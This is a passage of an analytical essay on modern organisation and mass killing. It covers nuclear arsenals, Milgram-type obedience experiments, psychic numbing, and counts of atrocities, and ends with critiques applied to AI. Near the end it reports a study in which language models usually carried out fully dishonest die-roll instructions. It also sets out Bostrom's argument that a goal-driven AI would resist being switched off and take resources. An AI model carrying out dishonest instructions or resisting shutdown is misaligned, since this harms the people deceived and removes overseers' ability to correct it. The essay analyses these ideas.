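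The decline in the world's total warheads has also become misleading, because it continues only as Russia and the United States dismantle weapons they retired long ago. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), military stockpiles, the warheads that armed forces could use, rose by about 130 during 2025 to 9,745. That is a small change in an uncertain estimate, and Russia accounts for most of it in the country figures from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising again in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

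Treaties no longer limit the largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year and that Donald Trump had ignored the offer because he wanted a treaty that included China. China refuses to accept limits until the other two have cut their much larger arsenals. In May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

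On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue about nuclear risks but set no timetable for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, said the same in 2022, and that no negotiations are taking place in any format.

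Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, quotes Trump as saying at the meeting, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them." Each of the three governments cites the others' weapons as its reason for keeping or adding to its own. Ellul's argument from competition, that only a technical force can oppose a technical force, explains this much better than the claim that arsenals persist through their own momentum, which Trump's remark resembles. Ellul's argument also fits South Africa, which gave up its bombs when it no longer had an enemy to use them against.

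## Experiments and surveys on obedience, distance and large numbers

The policemen at Józefów stood next to their victims, but they were also among comrades, at war and exposed to years of propaganda, and historians cannot rerun that day with one of these factors removed. Testing the detachment claim, that organisation and distance weaken moral restraint, requires changing the distance while keeping everything else the same. Psychologists have tried to do this with fake electric shocks and, more recently, with dice.

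### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known of these experiments between August 1961 and May 1962. Volunteers answered an advertisement for a study of memory, and each drew the role of "teacher" in a rigged lottery. The teacher read out word pairs to a "learner", who was Milgram's accomplice, and pressed a switch to give him a shock when he made a mistake. The thirty switches were labelled from 15 to 450 volts, and an experimenter told the teacher to move up one after each mistake. The shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter prompted him to continue up to four times, more firmly each time. Milgram counted him as obedient if he pressed the last switch.

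Milgram ran 23 variations of his obedience experiment, and the differences between them matter more here than the single result textbooks usually give, that about two thirds of the participants obeyed. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. The table shows nine variations, each with 40 participants.

| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
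|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, does not cry out | 26 |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 |
| Another volunteer presses the switch | 37 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to go on | 29 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 |
| Teacher chooses the level of shock himself | 1 |

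Obedience fell when the learner was in the room, as the detachment claim predicts. The further drop from 16 to 12 could easily be chance in groups this small. The learner's screams made no difference when he was behind a wall, which is odd, since the teacher could hear that he was hurting someone.

In the variation closest to the work of the clerk in the railway timetable office, the participant only read out the word pairs while an accomplice posing as another volunteer pressed the switch. Of 40 participants, 37 stayed to the end. None of the ten textbooks that Haslam and colleagues surveyed mentioned this result. In their statistical analysis of 21 variations and 740 people, leaving the switch to someone else multiplied the odds of full obedience by about nine. But that estimate rests on a single variation, and the accomplice also set an example by pressing the switch without protest. When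 two accomplices urged the participant on but he had to press the switch himself, 29 obeyed. Example and encouragement may therefore explain some of the rise from 25 to 37, and the division of labour perhaps explains more of it.

Distance from the experimenter had the opposite effect. When he gave his instructions and left, only 9 of 40 participants went to the end. A clerk in a large organisation may be far from the victims, but if he is also far from his superiors, that second distance makes him less likely to obey. When teachers chose the shock level themselves, only one in 40 went to the top. Hardly anyone wanted to hurt the learner, so distance alone did not produce the harm without somebody telling the participants to do it.

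Milgram compared groups that he had tested months apart, so something besides distance may have changed. The Polish psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb avoided this problem by randomly assigning 160 people to four seating plans, in a version that stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. According to SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 57 of 80 people obeyed throughout when the learner was in the room with them, and 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. With the experimenter present, 69 of 80 obeyed, against 59 of 80 when he sat next door. The two pairs should have the same total but differ by one, so at least one figure is wrong. Both of Milgram's distance effects appeared again but were smaller, perhaps because the early switches are easier to press.

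### Later replications and doubts about the shocks

Researchers now stop the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) copied a variation in which the learner first demands to be let out at that point. In Milgram's original, 79 per cent of the participants who went past 150 volts continued to the end. Burger tested 70 American adults. In his basic version, 70 per cent were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's participants. If the old ratio still held, about 55 per cent would have continued to the end. Burger also showed some participants an accomplice who refused to go on. To his surprise, this hardly reduced obedience, although two refusers had nearly eliminated it in Milgram's laboratory.

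*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) found similar obedience in Poland. SPSP, the society behind the journal that published the study, reports that 90 per cent of the 80 participants pressed all ten switches. That figure is not directly comparable with Milgram's two thirds, because his participants had to press thirty switches to reach the end.

A more damaging doubt is whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, with data from 656 questionnaires. In 18 of the 23 variations, people who fully believed that they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than the rest. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt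 on his claims*, reports that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. If these findings are right, many of the people who looked obedient had guessed that the shocks were fake.

An article in Scientific American replies that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. A table in Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, gives both sides some support. About 63 per cent of those who defied him said they had fully believed in the shocks, compared with 48 per cent of those who obeyed. The figures rise to 85 and 74 per cent when they include people who had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. Obedient participants were therefore less likely to report belief, but most thought they were probably hurting a man, and continued. Participants also answered after Milgram had told them the shocks were fake, when those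 who had obeyed had an obvious reason to remember having doubts.

In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King had students give real shocks to a puppy they could see, so that the students would not doubt the shocks were real. All 13 women and 7 of the 13 men went to the highest level. Disbelief cannot explain that result, though people may be more willing to shock a puppy than a person.

### Why did they go on?

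Milgram himself argued that people obey authority because they enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel responsible. He drew heavily on Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil", and Bauman in turn drew on Milgram. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls Milgram's explanation increasingly unconvincing.

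Milgram's figures on responsibility are a problem for the idea that people who obey shift responsibility to the authority. He asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had defied the experimenter took 48 per cent themselves and gave him 39 and the learner 13. Those who had obeyed took 36 per cent and gave him 38 and the learner 25. The obedient did feel less responsible, but they had shifted the blame to the learner, who kept getting the answers wrong, and not to the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point out that participants may have felt differently while pressing the switches.

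The psychologists Alex Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher have proposed a different explanation, engaged followership, in which participants continued because they identified with science and thought the experiment worthwhile. "People are not zombies who follow orders without thinking," Haslam said in a 2014 University of Queensland statement. He and Reicher note that the phrase most like an order, "You have no other choice", worked worst of the four, while appeals to the needs of the experiment often succeeded. This matters for the critique of technology because a follower who believes in the cause is not detached from what he does. He is more like the SS managers Michael Thad Allen studied than the bureaucrats in Bauman's book.

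Grzyb and Dolinski have collected the objections. The fourth phrase also broke the experimenter's promise that people could leave whenever they liked. And when researchers presented the memory test as marketing research for a company, people obeyed just as often, although few can have felt committed to that goal. In their own experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski tested whether a bond with the victim would reduce obedience. In one group of 40, participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables, and 31 of them then went to 150 volts. In the other group they only tested him, and 36 did. The difference could be chance, though the people who had taught him did need more prompting. The results are too weak to support the paper's statement that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" behaviour.

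Recordings of Milgram's sessions suggest that both explanations are too simple. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of them. Participants were supposed to follow five steps for each shock: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch, and read out the correct answer. No obedient participant followed the procedure correctly from start to finish. They broke it in 48.4 per cent of the sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was still screaming and could not hear it. People who later quit broke it in 30.6 per cent of the sequences they completed.

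Part of that gap may arise because the participants who quit did so before the stage at which everyone's performance got worse. Even so, the participants hardly seem devoted to science. They do not fit Bauman's account very well either, because people who had exchanged moral for technical responsibility would have taken some care over the procedure, while Milgram's participants did it badly and kept pressing the switch. The tapes cannot show why, but they are consistent with people being frightened or upset and wanting to get it over with.

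### Do large numbers numb people?

Anders thought that the size of a crime, as well as the division of labour, puts it beyond people's feelings. The psychologist Paul Slovic describes a milder version of this, in which people's feelings do not keep up with the number of victims. He calls it psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used in his work on the survivors of Hiroshima.

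A simple function shows the idea. Let felt loss be *F* = *N*ᵃ, where *N* is the number of deaths and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* were 1, twice as many deaths would feel twice as bad. Suppose instead that *a* is 0.5, so that felt loss is the square root of the number of deaths. Then 100 deaths produce a felt loss of 10, and 10,000 deaths produce a felt loss of 100. The second disaster is a hundred times larger but feels only ten times worse. One more death adds about 0.05 to the first total and only 0.005 to the second. (The value 0.5 is only for illustration.)

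The function also predicts how people will value a rescue. Saving 4,500 out of 11,000 people who would otherwise die reduces felt loss from about 105 to 81, while saving 4,500 out of 250,000 reduces it from 500 to about 495.5. Saving the same number of lives therefore seems more than five times as valuable in the smaller disaster.

David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues tested this in 1997, soon after the Rwandan genocide. Students rated programmes that would save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to refugee camps, and thought the aid more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000. In another study, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant of 10 million dollars. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and about 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Participants who valued each life equally would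 have asked for the same number in both cases.

This is good evidence that people respond to proportions, which is not quite the same as being numb to large numbers. A programme that saves 2 per cent of the people in a camp may look badly run. Even if numbing is the right explanation, it does not support Anders's claim that larger crimes meet less resistance than small ones, because in Slovic's function felt loss rises more and more slowly as deaths increase but never falls.

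In a 2011 study by Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell, however, students recommended a shorter sentence for a swindler with thirty victims than for one with three. The students were judging someone else's crime, so the result is only weak evidence of whether the swindler would find it easier to rob thirty people than three.

The evidence for the identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more to help a single identified victim than a mass of them, is also weaker than it used to seem. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people to fill in a questionnaire and invited them to give some of the money to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with about a thousand people and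 reported in 2023 that they had found no effect. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, so the effect may still exist when people give real money. But a meta-analysis of earlier studies had already found that the average effect was tiny, and Maier's reanalysis suggested that journals had favoured positive results.

### Would people use the bomb?

Surveys on nuclear weapons come closer to Anders's subject. In a 2015 YouGov survey, published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary war in which Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier and the United States has invaded but is stuck. The President can march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop an atomic bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, and kill 100,000 civilians in the hope of making Iran surrender.

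About 56 per cent preferred the bomb. When the researchers raised the number of dead civilians to 2 million, 48 per cent still preferred it, and the share who would approve if the President chose it stayed at about 60 per cent. Under the square-root function, 2 million deaths should feel about four and a half times as bad as 100,000. The increase changed few minds, which suggests that many respondents were not weighing the deaths against anything.

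Besides numbness, a wish to punish may explain support for the strike. Some respondents thought the Iranians deserved it, and supporters of the death penalty were more willing to use the bomb. *Virtuous Violence from the War Room to Death Row* (2020), by Slovic and four colleagues, reports later surveys of a similar kind, in which people who favoured the strike also tended to favour harsh policies at home and to blame the victims. This is hard to describe as a failure of imagination, because a person who wants to punish the enemy may imagine the result quite well and like it.

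The type of weapon also had only a small effect. When the story offered a conventional air attack that would kill the same 100,000 civilians, support rose to about 67 per cent. Respondents were evidently a little more reluctant to use a nuclear weapon, so the technology was not what made them willing to kill civilians.

If Anders was right that people approve of such things because they cannot picture them, then a better picture should change their minds. *Still Taboo?*, a 2021 survey experiment by Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells, found that support for a nuclear strike fell when people read a vivid account of what it would do. This supports Anders's diagnosis and gives more reason for hope than he did, since a short text achieved some of what he prescribed spiritual exercises to achieve. But nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched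 *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. William Adams and colleagues polled people just before and just after it and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. Most Americans had by then argued about the arms race for years, so they may have learned little from the film.

### Cheating through a machine

In the last form of the detachment claim, people leave the final step to a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested a mild version in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, with 13 experiments and more than 8,000 participants. In most of the experiments, participants saw a die roll, reported the number, and earned more for a higher one, so they could earn more by lying.

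When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had a machine report for them. About three quarters stayed honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, such as "when the die shows 3, report 3", and about half did when they trained it by choosing among sets of example data. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, no more than 16 per cent chose full accuracy. All three of these cases involved a machine, so its use alone does not explain the differences between them. People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without having to say what they wanted done.

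Human organisations offer the same convenience, since a manager who demands better figures by Friday may get falsified ones without asking for them. In a 2010 experiment, John Hamman, Loewenstein and Roberto Weber found that people shared less money with a stranger when they could hire someone else to do it for them.

Köbis's team also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, some for a human assistant and some for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The requests to machines were not reliably more dishonest, but the language models usually obeyed fully dishonest instructions, while people carried them out less than half the time, even though cheating would have paid them too. Explicit prohibitions in the prompt reduced the models' compliance but seldom eliminated it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but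 the result supports Mumford's worry that automation removes the people who might have refused.

### How far this carries to organised killing

Lying about a die roll takes only a few pence from a research budget, and many people do it even without delegating when they think nobody is looking. The experiments show that delegation weakens the rule against this kind of lying, but not that it would weaken the rule against murder to the same degree, or at all. Anyone using them to predict how officers will behave with AI targeting systems needs other grounds for thinking that the effect extends to killing.

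Milgram's shocks are a closer comparison, because most participants thought they were hurting someone. But the experimenter assured them that the shocks would do no permanent damage, and they had reason to trust Yale. An official who knowingly schedules trains to a killing centre has no such assurance.

Far fewer men dropped out of the killing at Józefów than Milgram's results would predict. When Milgram's participants had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate, 70 per cent refused to continue to the highest shock. When they could choose the shock themselves, all but one stopped short of the maximum. Major Trapp's men stood just as close to their victims, and at least some of them had a way out, yet no more than about a fifth of those in the firing squads dropped out. One difference is that the policemen had to live with their comrades afterwards, whereas Milgram's participants never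 had to see the experimenter again.

The experiments support the detachment claim better when it is applied to office work. In the one variation where someone else pressed the switch, nearly all the participants continued with their part of the task, presumably including many who would have refused to press it themselves. The claim depends on this kind of behavior to explain the railway clerks and furnace engineers. But the variation tested only forty men in Connecticut, for about an hour each, and no ethics committee would let a psychologist study what months of such work do to people.

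## Counts of mass killing: does modern organisation or ideology explain more?

Researchers can't experiment with a country's government or ideology, so they have to compare many real mass killings to learn which matters more. If modern organisation is the main danger, the best-organised states should commit the worst killings, whatever their ideology, whereas if ideology is the main danger, fanatics should commit them, whatever their equipment.

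David Althaus and co-authors (2026) attempted such a comparison in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. They define a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain of their doctrine, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win.

They counted 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten worst killed 181 million, or 68 per cent of the total. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten, including the Taiping war in China, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which they split into three events. The other two are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between states, and the deaths in King Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

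They then sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths each, 253 million in total, by regime and by motive. Fanatical actors caused 69 per cent of these deaths and non-fanatical actors 16 per cent, which leaves about 15 per cent in neither group. Totalitarian regimes caused 60 per cent, authoritarian ones 30 per cent and democracies less than 3 per cent. The essay also gives the overlap between fanatical actors and totalitarian regimes, and the other cells of this table follow by subtraction.

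| Deaths in millions | Fanatical actors | All other actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 138 | 15 | 153 |
| Everyone else | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 174 | 79 | 253 |

Fanatics therefore account for 90 per cent of the deaths under totalitarian regimes, but only 36 per cent elsewhere. Their overall majority comes from the regimes that combined extreme ideology with extreme organisation. This is partly a matter of definition, because the essay defines totalitarianism as authoritarian rule plus "complete ideological control" and mass mobilisation. Calling a regime totalitarian already involves a judgement about its ideology, so the table can't show whether ideology or organisation caused the deaths.

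Althaus and his co-authors answer that the ideology came first. Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their beliefs years before they had a state, and they built the kind of state their beliefs required. This order is correct, but Hitler had published *Mein Kampf* by 1925 and killed very few people until he controlled a police force and an army. If killing on this scale needs both an ideology and a state, it may not make sense to ask which explains more.

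### What the count leaves out

The authors write that "we aren't historians" and that they remain unsure about many of their classifications. Some of their choices hardly affect the result. For example, they count all deaths in the Taiping war, although they think only about half came from direct violence. For the twentieth century, they try to count only deaths from direct violence. Removing ten million deaths from the Taiping total would lower the fanatics' share by only one or two percentage points.

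Leaving out unintended deaths matters more, because the critics of technological rationality were especially worried about harm that nobody in particular intends. The count includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because the authors think Stalin made it worse on purpose. It excludes the famines in British India, which killed perhaps 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. Officials who let grain leave India during the famine of the 1870s, because free trade was the rule, are a better example of formal rationality than anything the SS did.

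Althaus, replying to readers, thought that including famines would not change the result much, and a rough calculation supports this. If we add 30 million deaths for each government, the fanatics' share of deaths falls to 65 per cent if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical, as he thinks it should, and to 56 per cent if it doesn't.

The two exceptions among the ten worst events are also close to what Horkheimer meant by instrumental reason. In the Congo, where soldiers enforced rubber quotas, officers kept account of cartridges by making the soldiers bring back a severed hand for each one they had used.

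An older study, *Body Count*, ranks 276 conflicts of the last two thousand years that each killed more than 10,000 people, and sorts them by civilisation. Sorting by civilisation or creed lets researchers compare those categories. To test the capacity claim, they would need to sort cases by whether the killers had railways, population registers or a trained civil service, and neither study did this.

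### Enlightenment reason or its rejection?

Readers argued about the Frankfurt School in the comments on the essay. A doctoral student in sociology pointed out that Horkheimer and Adorno had blamed reason reduced to calculation and control, not irrational zeal. The student added that ideology is often most effective when it looks like plain reason, and gave the example of Indonesia, where the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66 with American encouragement.

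Althaus called the thesis of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* one of the most influential and most poorly supported claims in twentieth-century social theory. He thought it confuses two meanings of "rationality": skill in using technology to reach a goal, which people already had in antiquity, and a commitment to follow reason and evidence towards the truth. The Nazis rejected that commitment. They burned books, put the leader's intuition above evidence and preferred blood and instinct to argument.

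The reader then narrowed the claim, saying Horkheimer and Adorno had argued that a society can keep its technical competence while it loses its moral restraint, not that the Nazis were faithful heirs of the Enlightenment. The open question was whether modern institutions make this easier. Althaus agreed that this can happen but did not blame Enlightenment reason, because in his view Germany had rejected the Enlightenment's values "from the start and kept the trains running".

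He is right about what the Nazis believed, and Herf found much the same attitude among German engineers. The reader correctly understands what Horkheimer and Adorno were trying to say, although their more sweeping sentences made it easy to misunderstand. The two still disagree on a factual question about institutions, which quotations from Nazis can't settle.

Althaus's other argument was that barbarism is much older than modernity. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites estimates of 277 to 595 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people in early farming societies, compared with 75 in the twentieth century, including world wars and genocides. The early figures are necessarily rough, but if they are close to correct, they are strong evidence against the essence claim. They are weaker evidence against Bauman, who argued that modernity had made a particular kind of catastrophe possible,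 not that it had made the average year more violent.

On Indonesia, Althaus replied that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven the killings, and that the United States had failed to live up to liberal principles. Both claims may well be true, but the essay also finds some fanaticism in its two exceptions: nationalism in the First World War and colonial racism in the Congo. If nationalism and anti-communism can both count as fanaticism, it is hard to think of a large atrocity that couldn't be attributed to it. Althaus complained that critical theory can explain away any evidence against it, and his own thesis runs some risk of the same fault.

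### Comparing killings with cases that did not lead to killing

A more basic weakness of a list of atrocities is that it omits the fanatical governments and the efficient ones that never killed on this scale. The American political scientist Barbara Harff addressed this in a 2003 article by comparing 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or the mass murder of political opponents began during 35 of them.

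Harff found six conditions that helped distinguish the two groups. The risk was higher where the upheaval was severe, an earlier genocide had occurred, the rulers held an ideology that excluded some category of people, the government was autocratic, the rulers came from an ethnic minority, or the country traded little with the rest of the world. Her model classified 74 per cent of the cases correctly. Predicting "no genocide" every time would have missed every genocide but still classified 72 per cent correctly.

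Ideology is one of the six factors on Harff's list, which does not include efficient administration or advanced technology. Her result shows that most genocides since 1955 have happened in countries very unlike Germany. But all her cases began with a civil war or a collapsing regime, so she had few well-run industrial states to study, and the result does not rule out Bauman's claim about them.

Autocracy is also on the list, which fits an objection raised in the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. A commenter argued that Stalin, Hitler and Mao could kill as they did because they had destroyed the institutions people could have used to stop them. The commenter also asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical. It is easier to check whether a country has independent courts than whether its leaders are too sure of themselves.

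Benjamin Valentino put less weight on hatred, arguing in *Final Solutions* (2004) that small groups of leaders order mass killing when milder ways of reaching their goals have failed. These leaders need a fairly small number of willing killers and a public that does not interfere. He and two colleagues studied 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000 and found that governments were much more likely to kill civilians en masse when they were fighting guerrillas, especially guerrillas with strong local support. An army that cannot find the fighters can still destroy the villages that feed them, as the Guatemalan army did in the early 1980s.

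The leaders Valentino describes resemble Horkheimer's description of modern reason, because they choose means to an end and do not let pity interfere. But rulers calculated this way long before the modern era. In the winter of 1069–70, William the Conqueror laid waste to northern England so that rebels there would have nothing to live on. He had no census when he did this, sixteen years before Domesday Book.

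### The Taiping war

In the 1840s Hong Xiuquan, a village teacher in southern China, became convinced that he was the younger brother of Jesus and had to rid the world of demons. He identified the demons with the Manchu dynasty. His followers rose in 1850, took Nanjing in 1853 and killed most of the Manchus they found there. By the time the government recaptured the city in 1864, at least twenty million people had died, many of them from hunger and disease. Both sides fought mostly with spears, swords, muskets and cannon, although they bought some foreign rifles and steamships towards the end.

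The war is a clear case of killing on an enormous scale without an industrial economy, and of a fanatical creed contributing to it. But the rebels were also well organised, with a discipline that Weber and Mumford would both have recognised, though it did not depend on machines. Following an ancient Chinese text, they grouped families into units of twenty-five, each under a sergeant, and combined these units into armies of about 13,000 men.

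The case also shows the risk of attributing a whole war to fanaticism. Hong's creed started the war, but opponents who thought it absurd did much of the killing. The dynasty's generals were Confucian officials who wanted to restore order, and their troops killed thousands of prisoners near Anqing in 1861 and a great many people in Nanjing in 1864.

### Rwanda

In 1994, Rwanda had about seven million people and was one of the poorest countries in the world. Within about a hundred days, soldiers, militiamen and ordinary farmers murdered at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, and many estimates are nearer 800,000. That is 5,000 to 8,000 a day, a third to a half of Stone's figure for the worst months of Operation Reinhard. Soldiers had guns and grenades, but a large share of the victims were killed with machetes or clubs.

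The Rwandan genocide does not clearly refute the capacity claim, because Rwanda was well organised. Alison Des Forges, a historian who investigated the genocide for Human Rights Watch, showed in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999) how much the killers relied on local government. Prefects passed orders to burgomasters, who passed them to officials responsible for a single hillside. These officials were used to calling people out for compulsory communal labour, and they called them out to kill in much the same way, often referring to it as "work". Men at the roadblocks used identity cards, which had stated each person's ethnic group since Belgian rule, to identify whom to murder.

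The southern prefecture of Butare offers a rough test of whether popular hatred was enough by itself to cause the massacres. Its prefect was a Tutsi, and for nearly two weeks he and some of his burgomasters kept most of the area fairly calm. The government dismissed him on 17 April. Two days later the interim president came to install a successor and urged people to get to work, and large massacres began almost at once. Soldiers from outside also arrived that week, so the change of prefect can't be the whole cause, but popular hatred alone doesn't easily explain the timing.

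The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006). Most of them talked about fear of the Tutsi rebel army and pressure from other Hutus, and few expressed a long-standing hatred of their neighbours. Prisoners have reasons to say this, as Browning's policemen did. Still, their accounts suggest that the genocide's organisers were more fanatical than many of those who carried it out, and that local officials supplied much of the motivation that fanaticism did not.

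The Rwandan genocide therefore supports the capacity claim if capacity means administration, but is evidence against it if capacity means advanced technology. It also shows that killers need little distance from their victims, since farmers murdered people they had known all their lives.

### A war that has not happened

All these comparisons depend on past events, and the largest events dominate the total. Someone making the same count in 1913 would have put the Taiping war at the top and missed both world wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao. A count made today includes no nuclear war except the two bombs of 1945.

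Suppose, for illustration, that a very large nuclear war has a 1 in 500 chance of happening in any one year and would kill one billion people. The expected loss is then two million deaths a year. The 266 million deaths in the count, spread over the years since 1800, come to about 1.2 million a year. With these inputs, the expected yearly deaths from a war that has not happened would exceed the average yearly deaths from all the recorded atrocities together.

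The years since 1949 without a nuclear war don't rule out a risk of 1 in 500 a year, because at that rate the chance of getting this far without one was about 86 per cent. Nobody knows the values of *p* and *D*, and they can't be estimated by counting past massacres.

This also affects the comparison between organisation and ideology, because a nuclear war need not involve a fanatical government. Kaplan found an estimate that the full American war plan of 1961 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China, more than died in all 116 events in the count combined. If the United States had carried it out, the democracies' share of deaths would have risen from less than 3 per cent to more than half.

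## Arguments that carry the critique over to advanced AI

Computers did less than 5 per cent of the targeting for the American war plan of 1961, so people made nearly all the choices in it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and a refugee from Nazi Germany, worried about what would happen as people handed more such choices to machines.

### Weizenbaum: deciding and choosing

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements back into questions, without understanding any of them. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* retells how his secretary, who had watched him create it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum had wanted to study how people interpret what a machine tells them. He wrote at the time that people increasingly made important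 decisions in response to computer output, and that somebody had to judge whether to believe that output.

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) applied Horkheimer's critique of instrumental reason to computing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises its main distinction as one between deciding, a calculation that a programmer can in principle write down, and choosing, which requires judgement that draws on emotion and other things nobody can express as numbers. Weizenbaum did not claim that artificial intelligence was impossible. When John McCarthy, a founder of the field, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum answered that computers ought not to judge court cases even if they could. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, adds psychotherapy and battlefield planning to the tasks he thought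 computers ought not to do. One of his reasons was that large programs are incomprehensible. An engineer may know how a chess program works and still be unable to explain a particular move.

A University of St Andrews slide on *Computer Power and Human Reason* gives Joseph Weizenbaum's example of what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason". American scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, a barrier that made widespread use of landmines. The government built a version of it with electronic sensors, and the air force used the sensors to direct more bombing.

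This is a good example of people who could not bring themselves to say that something was wrong. But the proposal came from scientists, not a computer. They were capable of judgement and calculated instead, so reserving the decision for human beings would not have helped. Human judgement can also be cruel or partial. In a review he sent to the *New York Times*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg fairly described Weizenbaum's book as a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" (Lederberg (1976)). Its argument from incomprehensibility has lasted best. If nobody can explain why a program recommended an attack, the officer who approves it can't check the reasons and can hardly answer for them.

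### Instrumental reason and the orthogonality thesis

Weizenbaum thought of the computer as a tool that people would trust too much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, considered machines that pursue goals of their own. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine could be better than any human at physics and strategy and still have only one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he expressly excluded any fuller sense of reason that would include having good values.

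Bostrom's idea of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends is very close to what Horkheimer called subjective reason. Neither man thought that getting better at such reasoning makes anyone good. But Horkheimer believed that reason had lost an ability to judge ends that it once had and could recover. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and it would hold even in a society that reasoned well about ends.

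Horkheimer and Bostrom also disagree about who holds the goal. In Horkheimer's account, rulers and firms hold it, and the people who serve them have stopped asking whether it is good. In Bostrom's account, the machine holds it. That goal may be one nobody chose, because the designers failed to convey what they meant. A machine that faithfully carried out a dictator's wishes would therefore be a technical success on Bostrom's account, but it would also be an extreme case of the unquestioning service that Horkheimer feared.

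Bostrom's paper also offers a reason to kill other than hatred, the motive on which the Frankfurt argument relied. Bostrom pointed out that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it by staying in existence and acquiring resources. The paperclip machine would therefore resist being switched off, and might take materials that people need to live, without any ill will towards them.

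An indifferent agent could kill people in this way, but only if it pursues its goal without limit and can overpower anyone who objects. The orthogonality thesis is that such an agent is possible, and it includes no estimate of how likely developers are to build one. A machine trained on human writing may pick up human aims along with human knowledge, though some human aims are very bad.

### Højme's charge against Bostrom

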